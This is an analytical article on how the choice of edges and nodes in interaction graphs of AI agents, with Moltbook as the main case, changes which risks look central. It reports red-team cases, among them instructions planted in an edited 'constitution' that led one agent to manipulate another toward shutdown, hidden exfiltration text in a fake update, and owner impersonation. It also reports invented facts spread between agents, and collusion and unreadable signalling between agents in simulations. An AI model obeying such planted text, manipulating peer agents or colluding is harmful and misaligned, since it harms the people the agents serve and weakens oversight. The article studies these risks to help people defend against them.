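# Interaction graphs of deployed AI agents: how the choice of edges changes which risks look central

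## What an interaction graph of AI agents shows

An interaction graph of AI agents is a network diagram in which the points usually stand for agents and the lines for a stated relation between them, such as one agent sending another a message. An agent here is an AI system that acts over several steps with tools, memory or messages, and runs for a person or organisation. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting* distinguishes a chatbot, which answers and then waits for its user, from an agent, which also responds to the outcomes of its own actions and changes its approach when things go wrong. Analysts draw interaction graphs to find out which agents matter most and how far a failure could spread, and the answer depends a good deal on which relations the lines represent.

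*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company's general-purpose chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot has tools and works in steps, so it counts as an agent. It looks up the dates and sends a request to a second agent, which makes the booking. In an interaction graph, the two agents are nodes, and the request is a directed edge from the chatbot to the booking agent. An analyst may also give the edge a weight, a number for how strong or frequent the relation is. For example, forty requests in a month could give the edge a weight of forty.

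Reid and colleagues describe two versions of a flight booking. In the first, the chatbot sends plain text that leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses and buys a business-class fare from the wrong one. In the second, the chatbot fills in a form, and the booking agent finds two empty fields and asks the chatbot to get the missing details. This request adds an edge from the booking agent back to the chatbot, which the first version lacks.

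A path is a chain of edges that leads from one node to another, following the direction of each edge. If the booking agent sent its receipts to an expenses agent, a path would run from the chatbot to the expenses agent, even though the two never communicate directly. If the expenses agent then accepted the wrong fare as correct, that would be a small cascade, which is a failure, instruction or belief that passes from one agent to others. The path exists whether or not anything harmful moves along it. A layer is all the edges of one kind among the same nodes. For example, requests might form one layer and shared files another.

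These terms do not specify which events become edges. Whoever builds the graph has to write an edge rule that states which events count, the direction and weight of each edge, and the period covered.

### Who draws the graphs

Researchers use interaction graphs to describe whole platforms. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, took an early snapshot of Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, and drew an edge from each commenter to the post's author and from each replier to the comment's author. They used centrality scores, which rank nodes by their position in the graph, to look for agents at the centre of discussion and agents that bridge parts of the network with little other contact.

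A firm can use an interaction graph to supervise its agents. The reasoning behind one decision may be spread across several agents, with no single log recording all of it, so Reid and colleagues suggest that firms build a "network interaction graph" to show overseers how information moves. They make the suggestion in one sentence and leave firms to decide which movements to record. They separately advise firms to audit which agents share a base model, training data or prompting strategy, because agents with a common model tend to share blind spots. That audit also produces a graph, though Reid and colleagues do not call it one. Its edges connect agents that depend on the same thing, whether or not information passes between them.

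Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and report that designed coordination between agents was still rare by mid-2026, even though firms had many agents. Coding tools were one exception, since a main agent often starts worker agents for parts of a task. Productivity agents working for different employees could also come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. Reid and colleagues present this as a snapshot of a selection of firms. If it is roughly right, a graph of only a firm's designed agent-to-agent messages would be nearly empty and would miss much of the actual contact, which happened through shared documents.

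After something has gone wrong, investigators use the graph to reconstruct the order of events, which requires logs of actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs. Reid and colleagues list three ways this can fail. The logs may have gaps, they may be complete but still leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm grew out of many actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, searching for a single node to blame is a mistake, even with a good graph.

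A graph of chat messages alone can leave out a shared file that spreads a false belief, as an incident retold by Reid and colleagues shows. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues write that the shared file system carried the belief from agent to agent without any message. That is slightly too strong, since o3's request was itself a message and the agents also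 had a group chat, but the file seems to be what convinced the others.

### Calls for a study of interaction

Two papers from 2026 call for studying interaction between AI agents in its own right. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) made a call of this kind in its title in January. *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* (De Domenico, 2026), published later in *Nature Communications*, starts from the shift from stand-alone models to systems of agents that exchange messages, call tools and divide labour. It argues that understanding how such agents interact will matter as much as improving what each can do alone.

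The Gradient Institute research is more practical. Reid and colleagues wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it on 10 August 2026 as its first publication. Its premise is that a system of individually safe agents may still be unsafe. The department concludes in its own summary, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), that analysis should cover the whole system and how its members interact. For testing, this means assembling the agents as they will run in practice and letting them work through many rounds, because failures between agents often take time to appear.

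Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, draws on the research to advise organisations with several agents to evaluate them together. Before agents from different organisations interact, the organisations should agree on safeguards, monitoring and points of escalation. An organisation whose agent connects to anonymous parties should assume that somebody may attack it.

Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. That is a large share, though about two in three failures had some other cause. A second study they cite, by Barrak, examined a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. This result is relevant to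 research on both single agents and their interactions, because the errors began inside one agent and the later agents failed to correct them.

Reid and colleagues distinguish links by whose rules apply to them, which an ordinary network drawing omits. A link may stay inside one organisation that controls both ends, join organisations that have accepted common terms, or reach an agent on the open web with no governance behind it. On a graph, this would be a label on each edge. The type of governance also affects who can draw the graph, because open settings by default have no operator between the participants who could see all the traffic.

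### Moltbook

Moltbook gave researchers such a vantage point. It is a Reddit-style site where AI agents post, comment, vote, follow one another and join topic groups called submolts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) dates its launch to 27 January 2026, while TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* gives 28 January. OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent. Agents typically joined Moltbook after their owners sent them a sign-up link.

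Ayan used the site's public API to collect posts, comments, submolts and agent profiles for 61 days, up to 29 March. The dataset contains 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from 175,036 agents, which is about 93% of the posts and 79% of the comments in the platform's own totals. The API returned only about 100 comments per request, so for posts with thousands of comments the dataset has only a sample. A graph of replies is therefore missing edges mainly in the busiest discussions, where an analyst would expect to find the most prominent agents.

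Ayan found that 62.8% of the posts the interface returned were transactional. Nearly all of these were short lines of machine-readable text that claimed units of a crypto token and needed no reply. Fewer than 4% of posting agents took part in both the token trade and ordinary discussion. Only 8.2% of transactional posts drew any comment, compared with 61.3% of other posts, and 72% of posts across the whole site drew none. Under an edge rule like that of Li and colleagues, a post without comments adds no edge, so most Moltbook posts add nothing to such a graph. Most registered accounts add nothing either. TechRadar reports roughly 2.8 million registered agents by the time of the site's sale, about sixteen times the number that Ayan saw post or comment.

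The public data also lack some interactions that more downloading would not recover. Ayan collected what agents wrote, and his dataset has no record of which agent read which post. Reading can do harm because posts may contain instructions meant for other agents to obey. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions in Moltbook posts in 72 hours. An agent that read one of these posts and acted on it elsewhere, without commenting, would leave no edge in the graph. Private messages were also unavailable until a misconfigured database exposed thousands of them a few days after launch, along with 1.5 million of the keys that agents used to log in. TechRadar reports that anyone could have taken one of these keys and posted as somebody else's agent until the site reset them all.

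The data also don't show whether a person was directing an agent. Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as a site where only verified agents may post and humans only watch. But Ayan writes that the platform neither restricted human participation nor verified that its agents were genuine, so nobody can tell an autonomous agent from one that a person steers post by post. TechRadar reports that CNBC found posting seemed to follow explicit human direction. Some edges between Moltbook agents may therefore represent exchanges between two people.

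Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and the founders moved to Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing customers could go on using the site "temporarily", with no end date. Agents were still making low tens of thousands of posts a day when Ayan's collection stopped on 29 March. Researchers' graphs of Moltbook mostly describe its first weeks, and half of all the comments Ayan collected date from the first nine days.

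### Six agents, drawn twice

Moltbook is too large to hold in the head. An invented system of six agents is easier to work with.

An orchestrator, O, assigns tasks to a researcher R, a writer W, a checker C and a mail agent M. R, W and C reply to O when they have finished. M passes jobs to a booking agent, B, and does not reply to O. M also writes notes to a shared store, and R, W, C and B read them. O never uses the store. O, R, W and C run on model X, and M and B run on model Y.

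The first drawing shows only messages. Edges run from O to R, W, C and M, and R, W and C each have an edge back to O. The only edge that doesn't touch O runs from M to B, where the path from M ends. The graph looks like a wheel with O at the hub and a short tail through M to B.

The second drawing keeps the same six nodes but shows only interactions through the store. Its edges are read-after-write edges, each running from an agent that wrote something in a shared place to an agent that later read it. The four edges run from M to R, W, C and B, and O has none. M and B are the only pair that both drawings connect.

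Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, and remark that the specific channel changes the engineering details but not the core idea. That seems right for deciding whether a group of agents forms a system, but less so for choosing which agent to guard. If O stops working, R, W, C and M receive no more tasks. If M stops, B gets no jobs and the store gets no new notes, but O can still send work to R, W and C and hear back. If M instead keeps running and writes something false, the error has one place to go in the message drawing, but in the store drawing it goes to four agents, three of which report to O. The two drawings therefore suggest different answers about which of the six agents is the most dangerous to lose or corrupt.

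## Choosing the relation an edge stands for

Both drawings of the six agents are accurate, but they show O and M differently because neither was drawn with a particular harm in mind. Choosing an edge is easier if the analyst first names the harm, then identifies what carries it from one agent to another, and only then decides which recorded event counts as an edge.

Suppose the harm is a planted instruction, like the ones in Moltbook posts. Any text an agent reads can carry it, so the graph needs an edge from writer to reader for both messages and store notes. O and M are equally central for this harm, because each has four direct readers and text from either can reach the one remaining agent in a second step.

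Suppose instead that the harm is a fault in model X, which O, R, W and C all run on. The four can fail together without communicating, so the edges have to join agents that run on the same model. M, which had four edges in the store drawing, now has one, to B.

| Harm | What carries it | Edge to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Text that an agent reads | From the agent that wrote or passed on the text to each agent that read it |
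| Error in a work product | Output that another agent uses | From the producer to each agent that used the output |
| Simultaneous failure | A common component | Between agents that depend on the same model, tool, account or supplier |
| Collusion | Repeated mutual signals | Between agents that repeatedly adjust to each other's moves |
| Congestion | A contested resource | Between agents that draw on the same limited resource at the same time |
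| Concentrated influence | Attention | From the agent that receives attention to the agent that pays it |

The top two rows need different records, although they look alike. A log of opened files is enough to draw the edges for planted instructions. For errors, the analyst also needs to know what the agent did after opening the file, because it may notice that a figure is wrong and ignore it.

### The choice is an assumption about the world

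Butts (2009), in *Revisiting the foundations of network analysis*, noted that network analysis had spread to subjects as different as personal relations, neurons and the internet, and argued that its proper use depends on choosing the right representation for the problem at hand. The choice of nodes and edges is therefore a substantive assumption, and every later calculation depends on it. For example, R and W never message each other, but they share a model and a store. An analyst who counts only messages assumes that nothing relevant passes between them, and no statistic computed from the message graph can reveal what they share.

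Holme (2022), in *The absolutely most fundamental*, complains that early network science papers had to make such assumptions to get started, and that too few researchers went back to test them. One of his examples is the idea that a network's structure produces its function. He does not think the idea is always false, and he calls his remarks rough and ill-researched.

A related assumption is that something moves along the edges. *On Network Theory*, by Borgatti and Halgin, finds that Granovetter's theory of weak ties and Burt's theory of structural holes share a "network flow model" of social networks. Planted instructions and errors fit a flow model well. Simultaneous failure does not, since nothing travels from O to R when model X breaks. Paths also lose their usual meaning. If A and B share a model, and B and C share a calendar tool, the graph has a path from A to C, but a fault in the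 model need not affect C. Scores that rank agents make similar assumptions about movement.

Analysts can make the same mistake with shared membership. Montgomery's *Relationally Challenged* (2025) criticises scholars of international relations for assuming that actors have ties wherever they share characteristics or affiliations. If an edge means that two agents share a component, an analyst who reads it as contact between them is assuming something the records don't show.

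### Harm between agents in a live test

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records cases of the first three rows of the table. The study ran six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine with email, persistent memory, the Discord chat service and the ability to run system commands. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

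Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases and five more in which an attack failed or events went differently. They wanted to show that weaknesses exist and did not estimate how often they occur. Humans also started most of the agents' actions. The cases can therefore show that a carrier works, but not how common the harm would be in ordinary use.

A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with instructions planted in them. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to make other agents shut down and sent Flux a manipulative email to get it to do so. The researcher's only message to Ash about this was a reminder to check the constitution. A graph of chat and email would miss the edits that changed Ash's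 behaviour.

Ash also gave Jarvis the link without being told to. Shapira and colleagues show that Jarvis received the link but do not report that it obeyed the document, so their conclusion that this extended the attacker's control to a second agent goes further than their evidence. Under the table's rule, the edge from the constitution's text to Jarvis needs a record that Jarvis opened the document.

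In a different attempt to spread instructions, a researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update on a simulated version of Moltbook. Hidden text in the update told every agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the text and refused to post the update. A route along which harm could spread is therefore weaker evidence than a record of harm spreading along it.

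The same kind of link can also carry warnings that protect agents, and cutting it would block those too. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner, Andy, reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests.

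Doug was also the source of a faulty work product, a command for downloading research papers that it had learned and then taught to Mira. The command relied on both machines being set up alike. On Mira's machine it fetched a suspiciously small file, which turned out to be a test to keep out automated visitors. Mira noticed, and the two found an address that worked. The edge from Doug to Mira is correct because Mira used the command Doug supplied, even though the error went no further.

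The evidence for simultaneous failure is less direct. Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the company that supplies Kimi K2.5. Ash, Flux and Jarvis also used Kimi K2.5, so common-component edges would join all four agents. But the study documents the failure only in Quinn. Although a researcher also asked Ash one of the questions, the published exchange includes only Quinn's answer.

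The agents Doug and Mira both relied on Andy's Discord account to verify a claim, a common component that a list of models would leave out. A researcher had emailed both agents, claiming to be the real Andy and alleging that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, which was one of the allegedly stolen accounts. If the email had been true, both would have trusted the impostor. They also took each other's agreement as extra confirmation, even though both had checked with the same account.

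In another case of harm spreading by message, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond whenever the other posted. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The exchange itself was the harm, so an edge in this case should stand for a reply.

The other case happened after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it to warn as many people and agents as possible about a supposedly dangerous man. Ash emailed its contacts but couldn't post on Moltbook because of an unrelated suspension. Shapira and colleagues call this libel within the agents' community, but the recipients who contacted them about the message were human researchers. A graph with only agents as nodes would omit the confirmed part of the spread.

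### Collusion, congestion and influence

The evidence for the other three harms comes from simulations and one disputed case, all collected in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025). This study for the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin also introduces a diagram language called Agentology.

An Agentology structure diagram uses different symbols for deterministic agents, probabilistic agents and humans, and different line styles for one-way information or delegation, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment or a technical subsystem. In the six-agent system, O's exchanges with R would get the two-way communication line, and M's notes in the store would get the coordination line. No line style represents dependence on the same model, so an analyst could show it only with a text label or by grouping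 the agents. A second type of diagram shows processes over time, with solid arrows for sequence and dashed arrows for feedback.

Darius and colleagues assume that similar structures produce similar effects and therefore similar risks, which is close to the idea that Holme says too few people have tested. But they write that structure alone will not predict the effect, and that Agentology has a syntax but no semantics yet.

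They use the diagrams to work through five patterns. Four belong to an imagined electricity grid run partly by AI agents:

- herding, where trading agents copy a price rise and make it larger
- tacit collusion, where pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement
- chaotic markets, where trend-followers, agents that bet against trends and manipulators interact
- emergent communication, where agents develop signals that people cannot read

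The fifth pattern is implicit social scoring in a welfare system. One agency's agent labels a citizen high-risk, other agencies' agents reuse the label, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation. The scenario draws on real automated welfare systems, but Darius and colleagues constructed all five patterns rather than observing them among deployed agents.

The grid also shows why a single type of edge is not enough. Its participants trade electricity under contracts, but the electricity moves through one connected network. Collusion concerns bids and prices, while a blackout can spread through the physical grid between parties that have no contract with each other.

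The study ends with seventeen risks in seven categories: communication, start-up, limit, exit, coalition-building, resource management and complexification. "Limit" risks are bad patterns that a system settles into over time, and "complexification" risks combine simpler ones. The categories are useful for listing harms but do not determine which relation an edge should stand for. Coalition-building, for example, includes echo chambers, which can spread through shared text, tacit collusion, which can spread through visible prices, and control by a small group of agents, which can spread through attention.

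Agents can collude without exchanging messages. One firm's pricing agent raises its price, a rival's agent observes the change and follows, and the first agent learns that the higher price is more profitable. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which learning agents set prices for charging electric cars. The agents scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, a range that Darius and colleagues interpret as moderate.

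They also cite the American case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and allegedly used their sensitive data to align those rents. If so, the rents were aligned through a common supplier, and the landlords did not have to watch one another's prices. A graph whose edges represent mutual signals could miss this arrangement, whereas a graph whose edges represent common components would show it. Knowing that the harm is "collusion" is therefore not enough to choose the edge.

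Congestion can also occur without communication. In an experiment by Altmann and colleagues, two agents started in rooms joined by a narrow passage, and each had to collect an item from the other's room. They often blocked each other, but a message graph of the experiment has no edges because they could not communicate. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen language models in a simulation where agents share a resource they need to keep going, and the highest survival rate was below 54%.

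Ashery and colleagues studied influence by having agents based on the same language model play a game in which they settle on shared names. Once the minority using a different name reached a critical size, the whole population adopted that name. An edge for this harm runs from the agent that made a choice to the agent that saw it. Li and colleagues drew their Moltbook edges in the opposite direction, from commenter to author. Even with edges in the right direction, counting each agent's audience would miss the minority's power, which came from its size.

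Darius and colleagues used AI-generated summaries, which they checked, for the literature survey that includes the work of Altmann, Piatti and Ashery. The original papers are a safer source for their results.

### One general graph or several layers

A firm that records every kind of contact in one graph, instead of naming the harm first, does the work only once and may notice a risk nobody had thought to name. *Agents of Chaos* supports this view. Shapira and colleagues were looking for unknown weaknesses, and they did not design any experiment to produce Doug's warning to Mira. A team that had logged only model suppliers, because it was worried about simultaneous failure, would have no record of that warning.

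The disagreement is partly about what a network is. In *On Network Theory*, Borgatti and Halgin distinguish realist and nominalist views. Realists hold that the network exists before anyone studies it and that the analyst tries to record it faithfully, while nominalists hold that the analyst's question determines which ties make up the network. A general-purpose graph makes most sense under the realist view.

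There is a strong case for collecting data on several types of relation. Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, define a social network as a set of nodes tied by one or more types of relations, so one dataset can hold several types. A firm can record each event once, with its time, its kind and every participant, and draw the layers separately afterwards.

The firm loses information when it merges the layers and drops the labels. If the messages, the store and the shared models of the six-agent system go into one such graph, 11 of the 15 possible pairs have an edge. M has five neighbours, and O, R, W and C have four each. The orchestrator now looks no more important than the agents it directs, and nobody can tell from the graph whether the edge between O and R stands for a task or a shared model.

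Separate layers only partly answer the objection, because a firm cannot draw a layer from events it never logged. The public Moltbook data, for example, does not record what agents read. A firm has to turn on read logs before an incident, and those logs take up storage and may expose private material. Someone therefore has to think about likely harms before collection begins, even if the records later serve other purposes. An unlabelled graph is still useful as a quick first check for unexpected contact, provided the analyst then finds out what passed between the agents.

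### When pairs are not enough

An ordinary edge joins two agents, but some harms depend on three or more acting together. Suppose the shared store can handle 100 requests a minute, and R, W and C each send 40. The store can handle the 80 requests from any two agents, but the 120 from all three slow it down for everyone. No pair causes the congestion, so the analyst has to record the three as one interaction. Network scientists call an edge that joins more than two nodes a hyperedge.

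Approvals raise the same problem. If O releases a report only when R, W and C have all approved it, a mistake gets out only if all three miss it. Three separate edges into O would wrongly suggest that the mistake gets out if any one approver misses it.

Darius and colleagues also cite tests by Erisken and colleagues, who could not predict how a group of language models would behave by adding up the results of each model alone. But that doesn't show that results from pairs of models would also have been insufficient.

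A practical rule is to record the participants as a group whenever the effect on one agent depends on who else took part. If M writes a note and four agents each read it and react on their own, four ordinary edges are enough. If the four act only once they have all agreed, the record should keep them together. When in doubt, the analyst should store the full list of participants, since it is easy to turn a list into pairs but often impossible to recover the list from the pairs. For example, edges between R and W, W and C, and R and C could come from one meeting of three agents or three meetings of two.

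### What would show that the edge is false?

Before using an edge rule, an analyst should know what record would prove one of its edges wrong. If an edge means that a planted instruction passed from one agent to another through a file, an access log could show that the second agent never opened the file, or last opened it before the instruction was added. If it means that an error spread, a version history could show that the second agent worked from another source. If it means that two agents share a model, a configuration file could show that they ran on different models on the day in question.

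Drawing edges for the other harms requires records of behaviour over time. An edge for collusion is doubtful if both firms' prices simply followed the same rise in costs. An edge for congestion is false if the resource never came near its limit. An edge for influence is also false if the second agent made its choice before it saw the first agent's.

An incident in *Agents of Chaos* shows how such a check can change the account. Before the planned loop between Ash and Flux, two agents had seemed to be caught in one by accident, and their alarmed owner took Flux down. It then emerged that a user had stepped in every few messages and made them write more. An edge for contact would have been correct, since the agents did message each other, but an edge meaning that they kept each other going would have been false. Only a record that included the user's messages could show this. An analyst who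 cannot name a record that would count against an edge should mark that edge as an assumption in the graph.

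## Deciding what counts as one node

An edge rule doesn't specify what counts as a node. Each agent in the six-agent system is one node only because the example was set up that way. In a real system, R might run as three copies, M and B might log in with the same mail account, and all six agents might belong to one firm. Each of these conditions would suggest a different set of nodes.

The smallest candidate for a node is a running instance, one execution of an agent with its own working context. A node can also be an account, meaning a login that a platform recognises, or a persistent agent, meaning whatever keeps the same memory and instructions from one session to the next. The analyst can also use the person or firm that runs the agent, or the model it runs on.

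### Matching the node to the harm

A planted instruction that exists only in an agent's working context disappears when that run ends, so the analyst needs a node for each instance to find out which copy of R read a bad note. If R saved the instruction to memory, later copies would pick it up too, and a single node for the persistent agent would be better. Ash, one of the agents tested by Shapira and colleagues, kept the link to its doctored constitution in a memory file, so the danger outlasted any single session. Ash also used email, Discord and Moltbook, so a graph with one node per account would have shown it as several agents.

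Accounts are the right nodes when the harm depends on credentials. Someone who steals an account's key can act as that account, whichever agent normally uses it. Accounts are also the unit a platform can suspend.

The person or firm running the agents is usually a better choice of node for studying collusion and concentrated influence. Ten accounts that recommend the same token are weak evidence of its popularity if one person runs them all. Models make sense as nodes when the concern is that everything built on the same model will fail together.

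Nodes also change over time. An owner may replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions while the account name stays the same. It can also be unclear whether an agent remembers earlier sessions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) says that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions, but *When Agents Talk* (Cheong, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study by 10a Labs, lists a memory file among the files that give the same agents continuity. Owners probably set up their agents differently, so some Moltbook accounts would be persistent agents and others only names shared by successive sessions.

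### Ten accounts, one owner

Suppose twenty accounts write 100 comments on a small forum. One owner runs ten of the accounts. Each of those accounts comments once on each of the same three outsiders' posts and once on posts by each of three other accounts with the same owner, for a total of 60 comments. The other ten accounts have ten different owners, and each comments once on posts by each of four others in that group, for a total of 40.

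| | One node per account | One node per owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 20 | 11 |
| Directed edges between different nodes | 100 | 43 |
| Largest share of comments from one node | 6% | 60% |
| Outgoing edges of each node run by the large owner | 6 | 3 |

After the merger, the large owner writes 60% of the forum's comments but has fewer outgoing edges than any of the other ten owners. Its ten accounts all commented on the same three outside targets, so their edges collapse into three heavy ones. Comments between the sister accounts become loops from a node to itself, which analysts often drop. If the analyst also removes those 30 comments from the total, the owner's share falls to 30 out of 70, or about 43%. Each of the three outside targets now has nine fewer commenters, because the ten accounts count as one.

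Splitting a node has the opposite effect. If O sends its research tasks to three copies of R and each copy gets a node, O has six outgoing message edges instead of four, although the amount of work is the same.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a different study from the one by Li and colleagues, describes four accounts that could be merged into one node. Together they wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in an early collection (32.4%), and the busiest account wrote 11.4%. On 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all their dated comments were from 5 February. Li concludes that a single operator controlled all four.

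Li's check of the wording makes it less certain that the four accounts had a single operator. Each account's comments varied more in wording than an ordinary commenter's, which Li says counts against this, though one person using varied templates could also produce that result. The four may still count as one node in a graph of influence even if several people ran them, because they seem to have acted together, but that would not be enough for a graph of legal responsibility.

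The 32.4% is the four accounts' share of the comments Li had collected by then. Li puts the platform's total over the full fortnight at 3.86 million, so the four accounts may have been a much smaller part of the real traffic.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) gives every account its own node. Two of Li's four accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, therefore appear separately among the comment graph's top 20 "hubs", accounts that comment widely on others' posts. If Li is right, one operator runs both accounts.

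The case for merging is stronger for two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Cheong and colleagues traced 7,179 spam posts to them, all made on 31 January in two campaigns that both accounts took part in. The researchers think one operator probably ran both accounts, though they did not identify anyone.

### How many owners did Moltbook have?

The published counts of Moltbook's owners look contradictory, partly because they count different things.

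| Source | Finding | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz, as Li reports it | About 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents | Human accounts and registered agents in the exposed database |
| Li, owner data | 18,651 owners | Distinct X accounts in the agents' owner metadata |
| Li, name groups | 6,823 of 22,020 early agents (31.0%) | Agents in groups of three or more with the same base name |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 106,916 owners, eight of them with more than one agent | X handles linked to agent profiles up to 9 March |

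Wiz, the security firm that found the unsecured database, reported figures that work out to 88 agents per owner. That average assumes that every registered agent belonged to one of the 17,000 owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that registering an agent took a single call to the site's interface, with no login, and that a human then verified the agent by email and a post on X. A script could therefore have registered thousands of agents that nobody verified. Li notes that the site did not limit how fast agents could be registered this way. The ratio is therefore good evidence that the headline number of agents was inflated, but weaker evidence that a typical owner ran 88 working agents.

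Li removed trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot" and "agent" from each name, then grouped agents when at least three had the same remainder. The largest of the 1,448 groups was "coalition_node", with 167 agents. It is hard to believe that 167 strangers chose that name independently. The "Gpt" group, with 125 agents, is much weaker evidence of batch registration, because many people might name an agent after a well-known model. The 31.0% is a rough measure of possible batch registration. It could be too high because some names are popular, or too low because an operator can give every agent a different name.

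Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude instead that Moltbook had "no bot farms" and no operators coordinating several agents, because 99.99% of the handles in their data had exactly one agent. The data do not support this. If people had been free to claim any number of agents with one handle, some hobbyists would surely have claimed two or three, and more than eight of the 106,916 handles would have had multiple agents. This uniformity looks like a product of the registration process. The steps they describe include no stated limit of one agent per handle, but asking for a post on X for each agent would encourage anyone with many agents to use many handles.

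A handle also doesn't always correspond to one person. Somebody can open ten X accounts and claim one agent with each, which the data would show as ten owners with one agent apiece. A company's handle can also represent a whole team. In the profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, the median handle had no followers, and 71.1% had both a default picture and no biography. These may be throwaway accounts that large operators opened in bulk, or accounts that ordinary people opened just to register an agent. Missing profile data could produce the same pattern.

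The name groups and the handle counts are therefore compatible, since one person could own all 167 "coalition_node" agents, each with its own handle. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people behind Moltbook's agents, so an analyst who needs owners as nodes should calculate the results twice, once with every handle separate and once with the suspected groups merged. If the main conclusion holds in both versions, the missing owner data matter less.

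### Who controls an account?

Knowing who owns an account does not show whether a person or the agent decides what it posts. Li tried to infer this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a schedule, which Li calls a heartbeat. Li therefore expected posts to be fairly evenly spaced when an agent acts on its own and irregular when a person prompts it.

For every account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Perfectly even posting gives a score of zero. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts scored, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts for a score. The accounts Li labeled human-influenced therefore make up about 10% of all accounts.

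The score can also label an agent human-influenced when nobody intervened. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the database leak. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the study are about 68 hours apart. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one 68-hour gap from the outage would score nearly 2, well inside the human-influenced range. The method as Li describes it removes gaps of less than a second but not the outage. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook changed its instructions on 5 February from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that obeyed both versions would look irregular for that reason alone.

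Li did not know who actually controlled any of the accounts, and relied on the restart to test the labels. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that people brought their agents back first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the following days to scheduled agents resuming before their human operators did. These explanations conflict, and the restart is the main evidence that the labels reflect who controls an account.

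Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing the opposite way. They examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their collection, and 99 had irregular gaps between actions. Typical gaps were under four minutes, and many were under one. They concluded that automated scripts were working in bursts. They included comments, which Li left out, and looked only at very busy accounts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the results show that uneven timing alone cannot separate a person from a program. A person may start a script at any time, and the script may then post thousands of times in a minute, as Hackerclaw did.

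Cheong and colleagues point out that even a regular agent follows files in which a human has set its personality, beliefs and posting rules. They also report that humans could use their own programs to post through agent accounts, because a person or a language model could pass the site's verification test. "Human control" can therefore mean writing the configuration, prompting a particular post, running a script or typing the words. An analyst should record which of these occurred where the evidence shows it, and otherwise mark the form of control as unknown. When an agent posts by itself under detailed instructions, it may be right to treat the owner as the node for assigning responsibility and the agent as the node for tracing a planted instruction.

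### The author called "unknown"

Missing data can create a node that represents no particular agent. Price and colleagues gave the label "unknown" to every author whose name was missing from Moltbook's data. Only 16 of the 20,040 posts in their dataset had this label, but those posts received 2,035,507 upvotes.

Price and colleagues report averages that imply the 10,191 named authors received about 4.5 million upvotes in total. If the label "unknown" were counted as one author, it would have roughly 31% of all upvotes and look like the most powerful account on the site. Price and colleagues therefore left the label out of their account-level analyses, a choice they describe as conservative.

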